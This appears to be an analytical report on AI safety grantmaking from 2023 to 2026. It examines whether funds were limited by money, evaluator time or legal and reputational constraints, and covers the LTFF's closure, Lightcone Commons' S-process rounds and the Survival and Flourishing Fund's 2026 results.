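A study of rejected applicants could show how much good work a fund's decisions prevented, but the remedy depends on why the fund didn't support that work. A donation helps a fund that has run out of money. A fund that has money but no time to read its applications needs more people, time and judgement to evaluate them. A fund may also decline to support a project it likes and can afford, because of legal limits or fear for its reputation.

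| Cause | Signs in a fund's records | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money | Managers score projects above a fixed bar and leave them unpaid, then fund similar ones once donations arrive | A fund that raises its bar to fit its cash has no unpaid projects above it |
| Too little evaluation capacity | Long queues, applications nobody finished reading, unspent budgets | A fund may be saving money on purpose |
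| Legal or reputational limits | Approvals that never become payments, and referrals to private donors | Managers may stop considering such projects, which leaves no record |

In a hypothetical example, a fund receives 300 applications, of which 60 are good, and each good project costs $50,000. The fund has $2 million and enough staff time to read 150 applications, which it picks at random. It finds about 30 good projects, gives them $1.5 million, and ends the year with $500,000 unspent and about 30 good applications unread. Another million dollars would not lead it to fund any more projects. If staff had time to read 50 more applications, they would find about ten more good projects and spend the remaining $500,000. After that, the fund would be short of money, because the last 20 good projects would cost another $1 million.

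Now suppose legal rules also block one good project in five. After reading 150 applications, the fund pays for 24 projects and has $800,000 left. An outsider could wrongly conclude from the leftover money that there were too few good applications.

The LTFF's trouble in 2023 was mostly a shortage of money. That July, the fund had about a month's spending in reserve. When donations recovered, it became willing to fund the kind of project it had narrowly refused before.

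### Why the LTFF closed

The fund's last years look different. It still had about $3.7 million when its managers decided to close it in August 2026.

Caleb Parikh gave his own reasons for the decision, noting that his colleagues might weigh them differently. Few others made AI safety grants when the fund started in 2017, but by 2026 several had large programmes. The managers also had other work they thought would do more good than making grants directly. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons. Parikh also no longer wanted to make legally complex grants from inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which houses EA Funds. He did not mention a lack of money or of good applicants.

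EA Funds chose not to give the LTFF's name to a new team. Parikh thought that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, with Parikh as an adviser. It makes small grants to individuals and young organisations and takes applications at any time. It covers only the risks and other effects of powerful AI, while the LTFF could in principle fund anything that protected humanity's long-run future.

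The LTFF's managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, which they planned to spend mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round. Lundin could make recommendations, but the old managers would decide. The rest, about $0.9 million, went to the new fund so that it could make grants before raising its own money. Habryka was an LTFF manager and ran the platform that would receive most of the money the managers kept, so Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution. On $2 million, the fees would have been $100,000.

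The managers clearly still saw projects worth funding, since they sent their live applications to Lightcone Commons along with the money. But the LTFF lacked people who wanted to keep evaluating those projects under its rules.

### Are evaluator hours the limit?

Coefficient Giving argued in May 2026 that a shortage of grantmakers was an extreme bottleneck for AI safety, and rough public counts from that summer support the claim. Coefficient Giving had about 70 people working on AI safety grants and expected to commit $1 billion, or about $14 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation had about two people for an estimated $250 million. A grantmaker who had to commit $14 million a year in $50,000 grants would need to make 280 of them, more than one every working day, and so would have a strong reason to prefer large grants.

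The SFF's evaluators had a similar problem. Zvi wrote that in the 2026 round they faced a "huge torrent of applications" with no extra time to deal with it. The rules made them return to every application several times, often in short sessions, which took up much of their time. He said that nobody could keep more than 200 applications in mind at once and that the process was clearly breaking down. By 1 December, he had not had time to update his yearly guide to nonprofits (Zvi 2026, *Giving Tuesday*).

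Parikh doubted that a lack of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions well. He thought a more common problem was that people in AI safety failed to notice important considerations that others underrated, or failed to act on them decisively. He also thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop this insight, so the LTFF had relied on managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations.

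His position is closer to Coefficient Giving's than it first appears. He agreed that making a large number of small grants goes much better with dedicated staff, and the LTFF's slow decisions under part-time managers are evidence for this. Zvi, who complained about time, also believed he was useful as an evaluator because he spent most of his time trying to understand the world. If both are right, the scarce resource is the time of a few people with unusually good judgement, and hiring many inexperienced grantmakers would only partly replace it.

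The disagreement matters most for large or unusual projects. BlueDot made nearly 1,300 grants in ten months, and in the summer it had about one full-time person working on them. Most grants were worth a few thousand dollars, so a mistake cost little and a quick decision was enough. The same speed would be harder to defend for a $5 million grant to a new institute.

Funders can also save evaluators' time with better tools. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the company behind its software offered a salary of $250,000 to $350,000 in 2024 for an engineer to improve it. Zvi said that the tools, including those that used AI, were better in 2026 and that many easy improvements remained.

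### How Lightcone Commons works

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026, with $15 million to $25 million in grants planned for the first round and another round every three months. It uses the S-process, the method used in the SFF's rounds. Each evaluator specifies which project should get the first money, when a second project becomes an equally good use of the next dollar, and so on until the budget runs out. A funder can rank projects in the same way, or rank the evaluators and let them choose.

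Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million wants a project to receive up to $90,000, and a funder with $5 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $90,000 two to one, paying $60,000 and $30,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $60,000.

The sharing rule addresses a problem that Lightcone Commons describes on its site. Investors want to get into a good company early, but donors would often rather give last, because when others pay for the projects everyone likes, each donor has more left for the projects only they like. Under the rule, a donor gains less by waiting.

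The platform charges funders 5% on top of their grants. It keeps 3%, and evaluators get 2% of the money they direct. An evaluator who directed $2 million in each of four rounds a year would earn $160,000. Habryka expected evaluators to need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours in each round. The fee pays for more evaluation as total grants grow. It also gives evaluators an incentive to recommend more grants, since they earn nothing when they advise donors to keep their money.

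Funders need much less time. Habryka estimated two to three hours for someone who brings a trusted evaluator, ten for someone who must choose among the existing evaluators, and 50 for someone who wants to assess projects directly. This would suit employees of AI companies who have a lot of money to give and little time.

To reduce the workload, Habryka dropped several of the SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a fast advance payment before they can compete on equal terms, and evaluators don't have to look at every application. A screening team reads and labels each one, but evaluators can keep to the subjects they know. Zvi planned to skip most projects outside his main interests. When a project gets nothing, the evaluators may have thought it weak, or none of them may have examined it closely. Only the first gives a later donor evidence about the project's quality.

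Quarterly rounds also make applicants wait about two months if they apply just before the deadline and about five if they just miss it, because applications close two months before the recommendations. The LTFF's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days. Lightcone Commons plans to shorten the wait by giving individuals budgets for immediate grants. If someone gives a project $10,000 from their budget and the next round awards the project $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into that budget. If the round awards nothing, the budget stays $10,000 smaller. Habryka expected few such grants in the first round but wanted most successful applicants in later rounds to get some money within one or two weeks.

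The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round suggests that fast grants need not waste much money. The fund paid out $590,000 in fast grants beyond what its evaluators later recommended for the same organisations, which is less than 2% of the $34.33 million the round recommended. But the applicants had already passed a first check, and the figure excludes good projects that the fast grantmakers turned away.

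Other funders have begun to collect applications through the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* is an entry form for a fund sponsored by Ought, and applications submitted there also enter the standard round. Adding the fund's total to the standard round's would count these applications twice.

### The autumn results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds that year, with Jaan Tallinn as the funder. Its main round alone went well beyond that after Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The next table compares that round with the previous year's.

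| | 2025 | 2026 main round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money recommended | $34.3M | $63.1M | +84% |
| Proposals after filtering | about 120 | about 200 | +67% |
| Grants | 89 | 115 | +29% |
| Grants as a share of proposals | 74% | about 57% | −17 points |
| Average grant | $386,000 | $549,000 | +42% |

Without the $29 million that Moskovitz provided, the total would have been about $34 million, almost the same as in 2025. The evaluators found uses for the extra money through their rankings, which suggests that the SFF had been short of money, as Zvi had thought.

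The result doesn't show that all this money went to projects above a fixed bar, because the S-process keeps allocating as long as evaluators see some value in the next grant. The evaluators were also very short of time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) gave the main track six evaluators and a budget of $10 million to $20 million. At the official 30 hours each, they would have allocated $20 million in 180 hours, or about $110,000 an hour. Zvi and perhaps others took longer, but the round also ended up with far more money.

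Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first recommendations around 23 October. By the start of November, the expected size of the round had grown to about $45 million, roughly twice what Habryka had planned. By the middle of the month, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and posted a report on what the round had funded. Any growth in applications matters less for judging a shortage, since the platform imported many of them from other funders.

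A list of grants shows how much money the evaluators moved, but their funding orders would show more about what they had to leave out. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says that evaluators may publish their orders, including how much of each recommendation the round filled. Habryka advises them to list considerably more funding in the order than they expect to direct. If an evaluator recommended $200,000 for a project and it received $120,000, the unfilled $80,000 is unmet need by that evaluator's standard. Several evaluators may recommend the same project, so a reader should combine their orders by project before adding up the unfilled amounts.

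### When a fund likes a project but can't pay

Legal limits have affected the LTFF since its early years. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* explains that the managers could only recommend grants, and CEA then checked whether each one served a charitable purpose and was practical to pay.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report lists $50,000 for John Wentworth's alignment research among the grants its author found most exciting, but the fund recommended it to a private funder instead of paying for it from donations. Earlier that year, the fund had offered to refer applicants to private donors if its public reports made a grant difficult. In the sixteen months to April 2023, when the fund paid 327 grants, Bergal and colleagues referred only two, worth $501,000 in total.

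Most of the LTFF's grants caused CEA no difficulty. But Parikh wrote that a meaningful share of the grants he was most excited about were unusual ones that created legal or reputational risk for CEA, such as some grants to individuals and companies. So the limits may have done more harm than their effect on the number of grants suggests. Parikh thought that CEA's caution was reasonable and that leaving was a matter of personal preference. The Transformative AI Fund can still make such grants, and CEA is trying to make them easier.

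Lightcone Commons gets around some of these limits by using a nonprofit for charitable grants and a separate company that can sign contracts with recipients that aren't charities. Individuals whose work counts as charitable can get fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives the money on their behalf. No funder can veto another's grant. But some of the funders can still make only charitable grants, and Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money to Russia or India. An applicant in India would probably get nothing even if every evaluator ranked them first.

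Worries about reputation are harder to document, because funders seldom give them as a reason. Lightcone Commons says that funders often police their grantees' associations to protect their own image. On Manifund, the regrantor Thomas Larsen gave at least $10,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and wrote that it "can't get funded from many of the usual places", though he also noted a conflict of interest. Lightcone has a stake in this claim too, since it lost Good Ventures' support and now sells an alternative. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million through Lightcone's platform even though his foundation had stopped funding the organisation itself.

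The clearest sign of such a limit is a project that one fund rejects and a less restricted donor then funds on the same evidence. Looking for such cases will miss the projects that managers learned not to consider. Parikh said he had increasingly shaped his choices around what CEA could handle, and nobody outside the fund could have seen this in its rejections.

### Expected money and money paid

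Much of the optimism about 2026 concerned donations from people who held shares in AI companies. Parikh wrote that other funders were very interested in how to distribute billions of dollars from AI company employees, and that he and his colleagues regularly advised new funds. Zvi expected a lot of money from people able to sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Both described future giving, and neither said how much employees had already donated.

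Zvi doubted that the new money would reach the best projects by default. He expected much of it to go to safe, well-known choices or to cautious organisations with the same blind spots, while small and unusual projects lost out and some of the money sat unused for years. He is an evaluator for a platform meant to prevent this, so he has a stake in donors believing him. His warning is still plausible, because busy new donors have even less time than professional grantmakers to look for small projects.

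Forecast funding may also never be paid. In Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Tallinn's $10 million for the first round depended on other funders adding $10 million. Moskovitz's $5 million and about $2 million each from the LTFF and the ARM Fund came to about $9 million, so anonymous and smaller donors had to supply the rest. Any of these funders could withdraw until the end. Once funders lock in their grants, they have two months to pay, so some first-round recipients might not get their money until around the new year. The platform permanently bars funders who don't pay. The SFF's $63.1 million also consists of recommendations, and after its 2025 round the SFF warned that some might not become grants if they were too difficult to complete.

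The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports $40.5 million awarded to 208 American community organisations and another $9.5 million in later grants. The foundation also committed a further $50 million for 2026. Only the first $50 million had gone to named uses, and none of the $100 million is for AI safety in the sense used here, because the fund helps communities and nonprofits benefit from AI. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion is for safety and security, but outsiders could trace only about half of it to particular grants by the start of November.

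### Small, early and politically sensitive projects

The SFF's results suggest that more total funding doesn't automatically help small projects. The round had 84% more money but made only 29% more grants, because most of the increase went into making grants bigger. If the average grant had stayed at its 2025 size, the same money would have paid for about 164 grants instead of 115. The larger grants may be justified, because Zvi had seen many good organisations that could use larger sums.

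People with small or early projects still had more places to apply than in 2023, including BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons. The best evidence that some of them went unfunded is the mid-2026 round on grantmaking.ai, where at least 58 applications got a reviewer's endorsement but no grant. Lightcone Commons then imported recent applications from that site, so a researcher could check how many of the 58 received money in Lightcone Commons' first round. If most did, the earlier shortage was mainly a delay. If few did, the researcher would next need to find out whether the new evaluators disagreed with the endorsements or never read the applications.

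Politically sensitive work had a new source of money too. In autumn 2026, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safer. Astralis and its partner Macroscopic offered about $10 million, with a first application that took under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. The call was open to strangers, who normally have little chance to apply to either funder. But most of the grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, so few would suit someone who needed $20,000 to write a policy paper.

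For American lobbying groups, the evidence of a shortage is older and thinner. It consists mainly of the refusals the Center for AI Policy received before it stopped operating in 2025, Open Philanthropy's comment that such groups had too few donors, and the high priority leaders at the 2026 summit gave to advocacy. Tax rules favour gifts to charities over gifts to groups that mainly lobby. If AI company employees put most of their donations into charitable accounts, lobbying groups may receive little of the new money, however good their work is.
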